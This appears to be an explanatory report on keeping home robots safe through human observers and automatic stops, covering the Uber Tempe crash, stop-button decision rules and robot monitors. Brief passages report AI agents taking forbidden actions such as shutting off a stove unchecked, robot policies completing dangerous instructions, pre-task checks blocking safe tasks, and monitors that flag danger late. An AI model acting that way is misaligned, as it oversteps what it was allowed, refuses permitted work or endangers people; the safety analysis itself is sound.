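On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the safety driver's attention almost second by second.

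The operator had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving for 31.5 of its roughly 39 minutes on public roads, and she spent 34% of that moving time looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

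| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travels at about 71 km/h | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves a bend, 74 m from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision, but delays any emergency braking for a second and gives no alarm | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Continues the delay | Looks up |
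| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hits the pedestrian moments later, at 63 km/h | Starts to steer left |

The operator looked up too late to prevent the crash. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

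The Uber operator had plenty of training and experience. She had taken the company's three-week course, which included practice with dummies crossing the road, and had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The investigators ruled out fatigue. She could also respond to a prompt. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that it was handing back control, and she took control three seconds later. The car gave her no useful prompt before the crash.

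The board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

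The operator broke a clear rule, but she was not the only one. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though managers rarely checked the videos from the cameras inside its cars. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Frequent checks would probably have caught more.

The NTSB described the Uber operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. In a 2010 review the NTSB cites, Parasuraman and Manzey used that term for people paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. Uber's operators had little reason to expect their own car to hit someone. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber recorded while its cars were driving themselves, over 18 months of testing at all its sites, another vehicle had hit the test car.

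Complacency is different from the vigilance decrement. The operator had set up the phone before the drive began, so her attention did not fade gradually as she tried to concentrate. A break after 20 minutes would not have helped, because she had already decided that the car didn't need watching.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that complacency is most likely when people have other tasks to do and the automation's reliability is constant. People operated a simple flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing the automation's failures if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they detected failures very well in both cases.

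### What is different in a home

Many household chores last only a few minutes, and unlike a car in traffic, a robot can wait between them while its observer takes a break. A robot folding towels two metres away also attracts more attention than a pointer on a dial, at least for the first few weeks. After that, the family may notice it only about as much as their other appliances.

Other differences make a home robot harder to watch than Uber's car. Uber's operator had one job, a fixed seat and a view through the windscreen, while a parent on the sofa loses sight of the robot each time it goes into the kitchen. Conversation also takes up the parent's attention even when they are looking at the robot, much as mental arithmetic did for Fukaya's participants.

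Interruptions also tend to draw the observer away just when the robot's surroundings are least predictable. When the doorbell rings, the dog runs into the hall, a child follows it, and the observer gets up to answer the door. Observers could remove this risk by making a habit of pausing the robot before they answer the door or the phone.

Phones are a particular problem at home, where nobody is likely to check on the observer. A carer may need to keep one nearby in case the doctor calls. If the stop button is also on the phone, the observer has to hold a source of distraction for the entire session, which is another good reason to use a separate stop device.

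Remote operators are more like Mackworth's radar operators than like a parent on the sofa. They sit at a screen, away from the robot's noise and movement, and may watch for a whole shift. So the laboratory findings probably apply to them more directly, but their employers can at least schedule breaks.

### Short shifts and a second observer

Breaks are the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that half an hour of rest between half-hour watches kept performance from declining. Before the crash, Uber required a break after at most four and a half hours of continuous driving. It later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Even two hours is several times longer than performance takes to decline in the laboratory.

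Watches over a home robot can be much shorter. For feeding or shaving, 15 to 20 minutes seems a reasonable limit, followed by a break in which the robot stays stopped or switched off. This limit is a judgment based on laboratory results. For a light robot picking up toys in an empty room, a longer watch would do little harm.

If two trained people are available, they can take turns watching. The robot should stand still while they swap, because the person taking over needs to know what it is holding and what it is about to do. A good time to swap is between chores, when the gripper is empty.

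It is less clear whether having two people watch at once is worthwhile in a home. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried pairs of searchers as one of seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, and that it did not help. A later experiment did find a benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening with a single screener who also saw inserted test cases, and found that the test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

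Besides looking for danger, a second person can help the first stay attentive. Until about five months before the Tempe crash, each Uber test car carried two people, one to monitor the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, who made notes on a tablet. The NTSB concluded that this had removed a layer of safety, partly because the second person also reminded the first of their responsibilities. A colleague in the next seat also makes it harder for an operator to do something else, such as watch television. Uber brought back the second operator when it resumed testing.

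### Staged faults

If observers miss dangerous movements because they never see any, one solution is to show them some. Airports take this approach with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners get immediate feedback after spotting it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard must take more training.

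Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 32 people searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. They found 68.0% of the targets in ordinary sessions. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target, and showed people where it was after each answer, participants found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms.

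However, in another experiment, people who saw only one of the two letters in the extra displays became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Similarly, practice with an arm that swings too far might not prepare an observer for a wheeled base that creeps towards the stairs. Nobody can list beforehand all the ways a home robot might fail, so staged faults should vary as much as possible.

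Staged faults may also need to be frequent. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the extra displays helped because they made targets seem more common, and in the experiment with 32 people they raised the share of displays containing a target from 20% to 40%. With the stroke robot, one staged fault in every 20-minute set would raise the share of reaches with a fault to only about 1%, and Wolfe's searchers still missed 30% of targets when targets were that rare. Reaches and baggage images are not strictly comparable, but a staged fault every few weeks would probably do little to keep an observer alert, though it could still help to estimate how many real faults the observer would miss.

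Warning people about the danger may not be a good substitute for experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations based on experience affect a search differently from expectations based on instructions. If the robot has made no unpredictable movements for a month, that experience may influence the observer more than a warning in the manual.

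A staged fault also has to be safe if the observer misses it. For example, the robot could swing its arm towards a cardboard box in an otherwise empty part of the room and then stop by itself. Observers should know that staged faults occur but not when, and they should press the button for every fault they see, without trying to guess whether it is real.

Staged faults also let an employer reward observers for catching them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards favoured some targets over others, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Uber had given the Tempe operator a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, citing professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The company could judge all three without knowing whether she was watching the road.

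### Giving the observer something else to do

Giving an idle observer a second task to keep them from drifting off may make them miss failures. In the flight-simulator experiment, people overlooked failures when they had other work and noticed them when they did not. Even a small task can get in the way. Recording an event on Uber's tablet took only one or two taps, but the operator had to look away from the road to do it.

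A side task might help the observer stay attentive if it keeps their eyes on the robot. For example, they could say aloud what the robot is about to pick up, or count the towels as it folds them. A wrong prediction would also be an early sign of trouble. But the task might become automatic after ten minutes or tire the observer out, so a team should test it with staged faults before relying on it. Folding a second pile of laundry while the robot folds the first wouldn't work, because it draws the observer's eyes away.

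### Checking hands and eyes

Uber trained its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, partly to keep them vigilant. Nothing in the car enforced this. A hold-to-run control does enforce a similar hand position, because it would stop the robot if the observer fell asleep and relaxed their grip, or put the controller down to answer a message. But an observer can hold down the button with one hand while watching a television show on a phone in the other.

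Gaze monitoring addresses that problem more directly. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The operator had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes before the crash, so a three-second limit would have triggered seven warnings. The NTSB welcomed the system as a step towards fixing Uber's poor oversight, but did not report how much the system reduced distraction.

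Instead of just chiming, a home robot could pause until the observer looks back. A sudden pause is dangerous in traffic but usually harmless when a robot is folding towels. The camera could be on the robot, so that it would also detect when the observer had left the room. Families may dislike being filmed while they watch, but a system that checks only the direction of someone's face would not need to store video.

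An observer can look straight at something and still fail to notice it. In the experiment with 32 people, Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that people missed 32% of the targets in ordinary sessions. In 17.8% of the displays with a target, they never looked at it. In about 14%, they looked straight at it and still said there was no target. A gaze monitor would not have flagged this second group, which made up almost half of the misses.

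## Setting the rule for when to press

An observer who is looking straight at the robot still has to decide whether to stop it, and for a second or so a dangerous movement can look just like a safe one. An observer who presses the button at every doubtful movement will miss few dangerous ones, but may never let the robot finish a task such as folding towels.

### Four possible outcomes

Signal detection theory is a mathematical description of decisions like whether to press the stop button. Helander and colleagues divided a reaction into noticing, deciding and moving the hand, and proposed using the theory for the deciding part. Under this theory, each robot movement has one of four outcomes.

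| | Observer presses | Observer does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous movement | Hit | Miss |
| Safe movement | False stop | Correct non-stop |

A press that comes too late is also a miss, although the theory in this simple form ignores timing.

Suppose the observer gave every movement a score for how dangerous it looked. Most safe movements would score low and most dangerous ones high, but the scores would overlap, since a safe reach past a glass can look alarming and a dangerous swing can start gently. Sensitivity, or d′, is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. An observer with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell dangerous movements from safe ones, while one with a sensitivity of 3 can tell most of them apart.

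The criterion is how much evidence of danger the observer needs before pressing, measured as how many times more typical the movement looks of danger than of safety. An observer with a criterion of 10 presses only if the movement looks at least ten times more typical of danger than of safety. An observer with a criterion of 0.1 presses on slight suspicion, and lets the robot continue only if the movement looks more than ten times more typical of safety than of danger.

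Helander and colleagues point out that managers can shift the criterion through instructions and feedback, but sensitivity depends on the movement's visibility and the observer's skill. At home, bright tape on the gripper can improve sensitivity, while telling a nervous relative to "give it a chance" only raises the criterion.

### The best criterion

A needless press costs a false stop, and a failure to press can cost a miss. The observer should press whenever the expected cost of letting the robot continue is higher than the expected cost of stopping it. That gives

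best criterion = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a miss)

If 1 movement in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss, which might mean a burned hand, is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, the best criterion is 999 × 1/10,000, or about 0.1. An observer who treats a miss as only 100 times as bad will use a criterion of 999 × 1/100, or about 10, and press too rarely.

The table shows results for two observers, each with a sensitivity of 3, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. It gives the total harm as an equivalent number of false stops.

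| Criterion | False stops per 1,000 movements | Dangerous movements missed | Average cost per 1,000 movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 232 | 1.2% | 350 |
| 10 | 12 | 23% | 2,330 |

The second observer misses about 20 times as many dangerous movements as the first, and the total harm is almost seven times as high. They seem much better to live with only because they hardly ever interrupt the robot.

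Stopping the robot at nearly a quarter of its safe movements would make it useless for most chores, though, and few people would keep doing it. With these numbers, the robot isn't ready for the task, and changing the observer's criterion cannot fix that. Raising the observer's sensitivity would help more. At a sensitivity of 4 and a criterion of 0.1, the observer would make 77 false stops per 1,000 movements and miss only 0.5% of the dangerous ones. Having the robot announce what it is about to pick up and where it will put it may help the observer reach that sensitivity.

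A safer robot also justifies a higher criterion. If only 1 movement in 100,000 were dangerous, a criterion of 10 would be right even after accounting for the true harm of a miss. The reluctance that Caruso and colleagues found when targets are rare is therefore partly sensible, but it becomes a mistake when people forget how much harm a miss would do.

No household knows these rates and harms precisely, and the harm from a false stop also varies. Pausing a robot that is folding towels wastes a few seconds, but stopping one as it pours from a kettle could scald someone.

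*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to household alarms in a simulated home. Among the failed runs, more than twice as many had a forbidden intervention as had a missed one. Some agents turned off the stove before looking through any camera, even when someone was just cooking. In the task with an overheating pan, they had 170 seconds before it caught fire, plenty of time to look first. The AI agents' errors are weak evidence of how people would behave, but the time available matters for people too. Someone watching a robot arm that is one second from a child's head should press the emergency stop before checking anything else.

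### Why observers hold back

People tend to choose less extreme criteria than the theory recommends. Helander and colleagues describe this with a formula:

actual criterion = m × best criterion + (1 − m)

Here m is 1 for someone who follows the theory exactly and 0 for someone who always uses a criterion of 1. A low m is called "conservatism". The term is confusing here because a conservative observer presses less often than they should when the best criterion is below 1. If the best criterion is 0.1 and m is 0.5, the actual criterion is 0.55. In the example with a sensitivity of 3, that raises the share of missed dangerous movements from 1.2% to about 4.5%.

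Pressure to "keep the line moving" or a penalty for restarting the robot can raise the criterion further. In a home, the pressure might come from guests waiting for dinner, or from a robot that takes five minutes to restart. A quick and easy restart should therefore make people more willing to press, as long as it still requires a deliberate action.

This part of the 1987 model is theoretical, and the pilot experiment did not estimate anyone's criterion.

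### Guarding the dancers

Benford and colleagues recorded what it is like to make this decision. In February 2024, a robot arm in their dance workshops was emergency-stopped after it replayed the wrong recording, one that belonged to a second robot. The two robots had different amounts of room, and cushioned seating stood close to one of them.

During a test, a dancer who had removed their prostheses was leaning back on cushions and watching the robot, while the button operator had her hand ready. Twelve seconds into the video, the operator began to follow the end of the arm with her eyes as it moved lower. At 20 seconds, the dancer pulled both arms in and glanced at the operator, while the person at the control computer made a worried noise and stood up. At 27 seconds, the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. At 29 seconds, it was close to the dancer's left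 thigh, and the operator pressed the button. The robot froze with a loud clunk, and the operator said "sorry".

The final swing left her only two seconds to press the stop, but people had been uneasy for about nine seconds before she pressed it, visibly so, and nobody had mentioned it. Under a rule that anyone surprised by the robot should say "stop", she might have pressed it earlier, at the 20-second mark, though the test would then have had to be restarted.

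The operator later said she had thought, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly". At least everyone could tell from the clunk that the motors had stopped; with a quieter robot, the operator might not be sure. On a Stretch robot, if the operator pressed again and held the button too long, the robot would be able to move again. Practising the press on the actual robot beforehand prevents this kind of mistake.

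She had also worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer "is having a great time". In another improvisation that day, a robot arm swung down and touched a dancer's back. The button operator tensed and grimaced with her hand over the button, but did not press it. She trusted the dancer, whose style she considered deliberately provocative. The dancer had felt where the arm was going, dropped out of its way and enjoyed the moment.

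That decision turned out well, but one harmless contact doesn't show that waiting was right. A caregiver faces the same problem when a husband laughs as the robot brings a razor towards his cheek. He may be enjoying himself, or he may not have noticed that the razor is at the wrong angle. It helps to agree beforehand which contacts are intended, so the caregiver doesn't have to guess from his mood.

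Afterwards, the team debated whether a robotics expert or a dance expert should hold the button. One member expected three people to have three different stopping points. The researchers chose the published examples to illustrate their themes, so the examples can't show how often operators hesitate. Still, these operators were reluctant to interrupt even though they were colleagues with a single job and no household chores to distract them.

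### When a stop counts as a failure

The way companies score trials can add to this reluctance. Under Figure's scoring rule, pressing the stop throws away the whole trial, even if the robot had put 14 of 15 toys in the basket before swinging a little wide.

Suppose a false stop normally wastes a few seconds, but an employee considers a lost trial 100 times worse. In the earlier example, this raises the employee's criterion from 0.1 to 10, just as undervaluing a miss would. The effect would be strongest when a trial is going well. Once the robot has failed, another press does no further harm to the score. It is unknown how much such scoring delays people, and a conscientious employee might ignore it.

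There are good reasons, however, to count every intervention as a failure. If interventions did not count, a robot that a person had stopped just short of a lamp could go on to earn a success, and a company could improve its results by intervening more. Excluding stopped trials would also inflate the success rate, from 56% to 70% for a robot that succeeded in 56 of 100 trials and was stopped in 20 others. Counting every intervention is simple and avoids later disputes about whether a particular stop was necessary.

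A company can keep the rule and still reduce an observer's temptation to wait. Outside reviewers could check the videos for dangerous movements that nobody stopped. If such a movement counted as worse than an intervention, waiting would no longer improve the score. The company could also publish the number of stops separately and avoid linking the observer's pay to the success rate.

Reviewing recordings reveals problems that a success rate misses. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people watch 600 simulated runs of a robot moving objects around a kitchen. They set aside 80 runs that were ambiguous or did not fit their categories. Of the remaining 520, the simulator counted 399 as successes, but 41 of those (10%) included a drop or collision. Each run had only one reviewer, so we don't know how often two reviewers would have agreed. If people have trouble classifying a recorded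 run, an observer will sometimes misjudge a live one, so a manager should expect some false stops.

### Dangers that look like ordinary movements

All of this assumes that a dangerous movement looks at least slightly different from a safe one, which isn't always true. A robot that places a phone on a hot cooktop may move just as smoothly as one that places it on a tray. An observer who watches only the movement then has zero sensitivity, and no criterion can help.

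In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in whether the result is dangerous, such as inserting something into a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained policies only on safe tasks, then gave them both kinds of instruction. On a real robot arm, one policy completed an average of 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the figures were 89% and 82%. A person with an emergency stop supervised every trial.

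The results show that a capable policy may carry out a careless or misunderstood request without any hesitation that would warn the observer. Because the researchers told the robot to do these dangerous things, the results do not show how often it would do them unprompted. More training on examples of refusal cut the dangerous completions to 0.4%, with no loss on the safe tasks. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and dangerous tasks that looked or sounded alike.

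The simulations also show why an observer has to press early. After training on safe tasks alone, the same policy completed 33% of the dangerous tasks, but in 61% it reached a position from which harm was imminent. The observer therefore needs to watch what the robot is holding and where the robot is taking it. This can give them more time than watching for a sudden swing, because they can see the danger when the robot takes a bottle of bleach out of the cupboard, several seconds before the bottle reaches the soup.

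### What household policies most often do wrong

Written rules should also cover common mistakes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine policies on 18 kinds of simulated kitchen task, with 900 runs per policy. The table shows how long each violation typically lasted and the share of runs in which it occurred, counting only runs where that check applied.

| Violation | Share of runs | Typical duration |
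|---|---|---|
| Carried object tilts more than 15° | 47% | 2.9 s |
| Contact force exceeds 200 newtons | 40% | 0.2 s |
| Robot moves an unrelated object more than 5 mm | 5% | 2.4 s |
| Robot touches itself | 4% | 0.4 s |

A person cannot react to a contact that is over in 0.2 seconds, so protecting against such contacts requires an automatic stop or a weaker arm. When a robot tilts a bowl, an observer has time to notice and perhaps stop it. But if the robot freezes in position, the bowl stays at whatever angle it has reached and can keep spilling, so it is better not to let the robot carry anything that can spill.

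The policy that completed the most tasks (82%) still broke at least one safety rule in half of its runs, so a robot's skill at finishing chores is not a good enough reason for a household to relax its stop rules. These results come from simulated kitchens with no people in them, and the exact percentages depend on simulated forces and strict limits. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons increases the average share of runs without a violation from 49% to 77%.

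Dirty grippers pose a different kind of problem because the observer has to remember what the robot touched several minutes ago. A gripper that has touched raw chicken stays dirty until someone cleans it, though every later movement can look normal. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checked robot policies against kitchen safety rules and found that collisions were the most frequent violation, while contamination lasted the longest. The contamination was built into the tasks, so its frequency is little evidence of how often it happens in real homes.

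Kim and colleagues found that 34 of the 39 drops in their recordings began with an unstable grip. An observer can therefore watch for an object that shifts in the gripper while it is still low over the counter.

### Model stop rules for clearing up a kitchen

These rules are for a wheeled robot with one arm that puts plates in the dishwasher and leftovers in the fridge. They assume that the robot moves no faster than 25 cm/s, that its emergency stop holds the arm still and keeps the gripper closed, and that one adult does nothing but watch. At 25 cm/s, the observer has about four seconds before the robot reaches a person or animal one metre away, if that person or animal stays still. Nobody has tested this set of rules, so a household should adapt it to its own robot and kitchen.

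Each rule names something the observer can see or hear, because "press if it looks dangerous" would leave the criterion to the observer's mood.

Before the robot starts:

1. Write down which objects it may pick up and where each one goes.
2. Turn off the hob and let it cool. Put knives, cleaning products and open containers of liquid out of the robot's reach.
3. Press the stop once while the empty arm is moving, and check that the robot stays still until someone resets it.

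Press immediately if:

4. Any part of the robot moves towards a person or animal less than one metre away.
5. The robot reaches for an object that is not on the list, or takes a listed object somewhere else.
6. The arm heads for a hob control, a socket or anything hot.
7. An object slips in the gripper or starts to tilt.
8. The robot reaches into a half-open drawer or dishwasher, or begins to let go of a plate before it is fully inside.
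9. The gripper touches raw meat or its packaging. Clean it before the robot touches anything else.
10. Anyone says "stop", or the observer cannot see the arm or tell what it is doing.

Do not press just because:

11. The robot is slow, puts a plate in the wrong rack or gets stuck with nobody nearby and nothing fragile or hot within reach.

After a stop:

12. Check that nobody is trapped and see what the robot is holding before anyone resets it.
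13. Write down what happened. Do not ask the observer to apologise or prove that the stop was necessary.
14. If the same harmless movement keeps causing stops, slow the robot down or rearrange the kitchen before asking the observer to wait longer.

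## Adding automatic stops beside the observer

If a gripper closes on a finger in 0.4 seconds, an observer cannot press the stop button in time, whatever rule they follow for pressing it. A robot's own circuits can react within thousandths of a second, and they are just as fast after three hours of towel folding. But a force sensor gives the same reading for a mint as for a heart pill, while an observer who knows the household would stop the robot from handing the pill to a child.

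Force limits are the fastest automatic stops. Vision-language models are the slowest and can take several seconds. The slower kinds can generally recognise more types of danger.

### Force and current limits

When a robot arm runs into something, its motors draw more current and its joints lag behind their commanded positions. Software can detect the contact from these two signals without a touch sensor. *SafePR* (2025) describes a robot that does this and then moves to free whatever it has clamped. Release took longer when the clamping force had risen higher. The paper's force limits for a human hand are 280 newtons for a brief knock and 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, for clamping.

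Suppose a hand trapped against a counter pushes back with 50 newtons for every millimetre the gripper squeezes it (an invented figure). The force would pass 140 newtons after 28 milliseconds if the gripper moved at 10 cm/s, and after 11 milliseconds at 25 cm/s. An alert observer needs about 400 milliseconds to respond. Even an automatic stop has little time to spare, so a force limit works best on a slow arm.

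The safe force also depends on what touches the person. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, explains that a tool or sharp object concentrates force on a smaller area, which lowers the force a person can safely take. A limit that suits a padded gripper is far too high when it holds a fork, and motor currents do not measure the sharpness of the object in the gripper.

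Force limits act only after contact, and they protect people better than belongings. Pushing a cup off a counter takes so little force that the robot would probably never reach its limit.

### Speed and distance limits

A distance limit can stop the robot before it touches anyone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the usual factory arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field. Between the two boundaries, its speed rises in a straight line with the person's distance d:

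speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) ÷ (d₁ − d₀)

Here d₀ is the edge of the protective field and d₁ is the edge of the warning field. If d₀ is 0.5 metres and d₁ is 1.5 metres, a robot one metre from a person moves at half its normal speed.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, calculated its size for a small industrial arm with a camera above it. They assumed that a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the system reacts in 28 milliseconds and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop:

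1.6 × (0.028 + 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.80 m

The person's walking accounts for 0.69 metres of this distance. If a surprised observer had to trigger the stop, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a signal delay of 0.05 seconds, the same formula would give 4 metres, about the length of a living room.

In a 900-frame test video, the camera system detected 91.5% of the cases in which someone was inside the stopping zone. One missed frame does little harm because the next follows almost at once, but a run of misses could let someone walk up to the arm.

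Home robots have to carry their sensors. In the in-home trial by Yang and colleagues, a scanner slowed the robot's base when an obstacle was less than 30 cm ahead or behind. But a flat scanner detects only what lies in one horizontal slice of the room. *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which a nursing robot's depth camera detected a low bottle that its laser scanner could not. A scanner might also miss a hand or a cat's tail on the floor.

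Trips take longer when a robot slows down near people. The robot in *GenerativeMPC* (2026) cut its top speed from 25 to 10 cm/s when it recognised a person nearby, and a five-metre trip took 46 seconds instead of 32. That delay is worth accepting when a robot is carrying a glass past someone's chair.

Distance limits cannot protect someone during feeding or shaving, because the robot has to touch the person. The limits also depend on the sensors having a clear view. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists lost observation, wrong predictions of human movement and delayed feedback among the ways such systems fail.

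### Detectors that a policy is failing

A robot can be about to drop a pan even when no one is near it. Failure detectors look for signs that the robot's policy is no longer working. Agia describes one called Sentinel, which runs two checks at once. One measures whether the policy's planned movements stay consistent from moment to moment, since a robot that switches between passing a vase on the left and on the right may hit it. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. Together they detected over 97% of failures, although Sentinel used only successful runs and a description of the task.

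Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for warning signs inside the policy. They recorded activity in one layer of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, during simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They fitted a simple formula that scores each step by how much it resembles the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, the formula scored a step from that period higher than one from outside it 97.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On failed runs with a shifted camera image, which they had not used for fitting, it did so 68.9% of the time.

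The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of steps in undisturbed runs scored above it. The monitor still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy often fails even without a disturbance. But a robot that stopped at each warning would interrupt a typical task about three times, and an observer would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

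*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports better results. In one test, its monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in only 3% of successful runs. But the typical alarm came ten steps after the failure began, which may be too late if the robot has dropped a glass. On a real robot, false alarms occurred in 13% of successful runs. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting the result of a proposed movement before the robot carries it out.

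In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) asked whether such alarms are worth acting on. They saved simulated robots' states at many points during a task and replayed the task from each point with different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 34 contained any point from which continuing or a scripted recovery movement had a good chance of success. If every alarm led to a full reset, even a detector that caught every failure would waste more time on unnecessary resets than it saved through early stops once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

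That calculation counts lost time but not injuries. Suppose one run in 1,000 would injure someone unless the detector stopped it, and the injury is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary reset. Then it would be worth accepting false alarms in up to about 10% of safe runs.

A more basic limitation is that these detectors flag failed tasks rather than danger. A robot that smoothly places a phone on a hot cooktop may show no sign of failure, while one stuck beside a wall has failed but poses no danger.

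### Vision-language models that watch for unsafe acts

Vision-language models can interpret what is happening in a scene, so they could in principle recognise the phone on the cooktop. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them in March on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household robots doing something dangerous. For each video, people marked when the danger first became visible, the point of no return and the moment of harm.

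The team also built a monitor, HD-Guard, that works at two speeds. A smaller model labels each image green, yellow or red. A red label triggers a stop. A yellow label makes the system sample images more often and run a larger model, while the smaller one keeps labeling images and can still stop the robot. The table compares HD-Guard with the model that had the best overall score.

| When the monitor flagged the danger | HD-Guard | InternVL3.5-8B |
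|---|---|---|
| Before it was visible | 25% | 54% |
| In good time | 15% | 22% |
| In the last 0.2 s before the point of no return | 12% | 10% |
| After the point of no return | 16% | 5% |
| After the harm, or never | 32% | 9% |

HD-Guard also took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond, and another large model took 6.25. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 1.55 metres in 3.1 seconds. Even a surprised observer would usually respond faster. Pu and colleagues point out that HD-Guard tends to raise alarms early, which offsets the delay. But an alarm raised before any danger is visible may be just a lucky guess. Every video contained a danger, so the test does not measure how often the monitor would stop a robot that was behaving well.

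HD-Guard's larger model receives only the last two images, so it would have no record of the gripper touching raw chicken five minutes earlier. The commercial models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a model that recognises a risk may still not act safely when controlling a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which tests robots' responses to 91 household hazards, gives an example of this with GPT-6 Astra.

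Speed matters less if the model checks a task before the robot starts moving. In the HazardArena tests, Chen and colleagues gave two models the instruction and a picture of the scene. The models caught 83% and 87% of the dangerous tasks but also blocked 14% and 15% of the safe ones. With the instruction alone, they caught more dangerous tasks but blocked at least a quarter of the safe ones. A household could use such a check to decide which tasks need a person's approval.

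### Tripwire

A large model can also specify in advance what a faster program should watch for. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with an AI agent that directs a robot policy. Each time the agent starts an action, it writes a short program called a tripwire that stops the robot under a set condition, for example if a person comes within 30 cm. The program uses a small vision-language model and a depth camera to check the scene while the policy runs. If the condition is met, the robot stops and holds still before the agent starts working out what to do next. The robot also stops if the program crashes or takes too long.

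The researchers added a simulated person to 168 kitchen scenes and counted any contact as a failure. The last column includes only tasks that the robot finished without touching the person.

| Stopping rule | Runs without contact | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks the scene only between actions | 61.3% | 31.0% |
| Agent keeps its first tripwire | 61.3% | 33.3% |
| Agent rewrites its tripwire as the scene changes | 81.3% | 38.7% |
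| Robot holds still whenever the person is within 0.6 m | 86.0% | 16.1% |

The fixed distance rule was the safest but left most tasks unfinished. The rewritten tripwires more than doubled the number of completed tasks, but the robot still touched the person in almost one run in five.

The simulation also paused while the models computed, which made them seem faster than they were. On a real arm, checks took an average of 0.24 seconds and the agent's decisions 4.3 seconds. If someone moves just after the camera takes a picture, the movement might not be detected until the next check, so the stop could come almost half a second later. In 40 trials in which a researcher blocked the arm or moved its target, the arm succeeded 25 times with tripwires and 5 times when the agent checked only between actions.

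An agent that wrongly decides a person is in no danger can write a tripwire that lets the robot get too close. A home robot should therefore also have a fixed minimum distance from people that the agent cannot change. This distance could be smaller than 0.6 metres, and the robot should suspend it only for tasks that require touch.

### Robots that ask for help

In another approach, nobody watches, and the robot calls someone when it needs help. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, calls this robot-gated intervention. In human-gated intervention, a person watches and decides when to step in.

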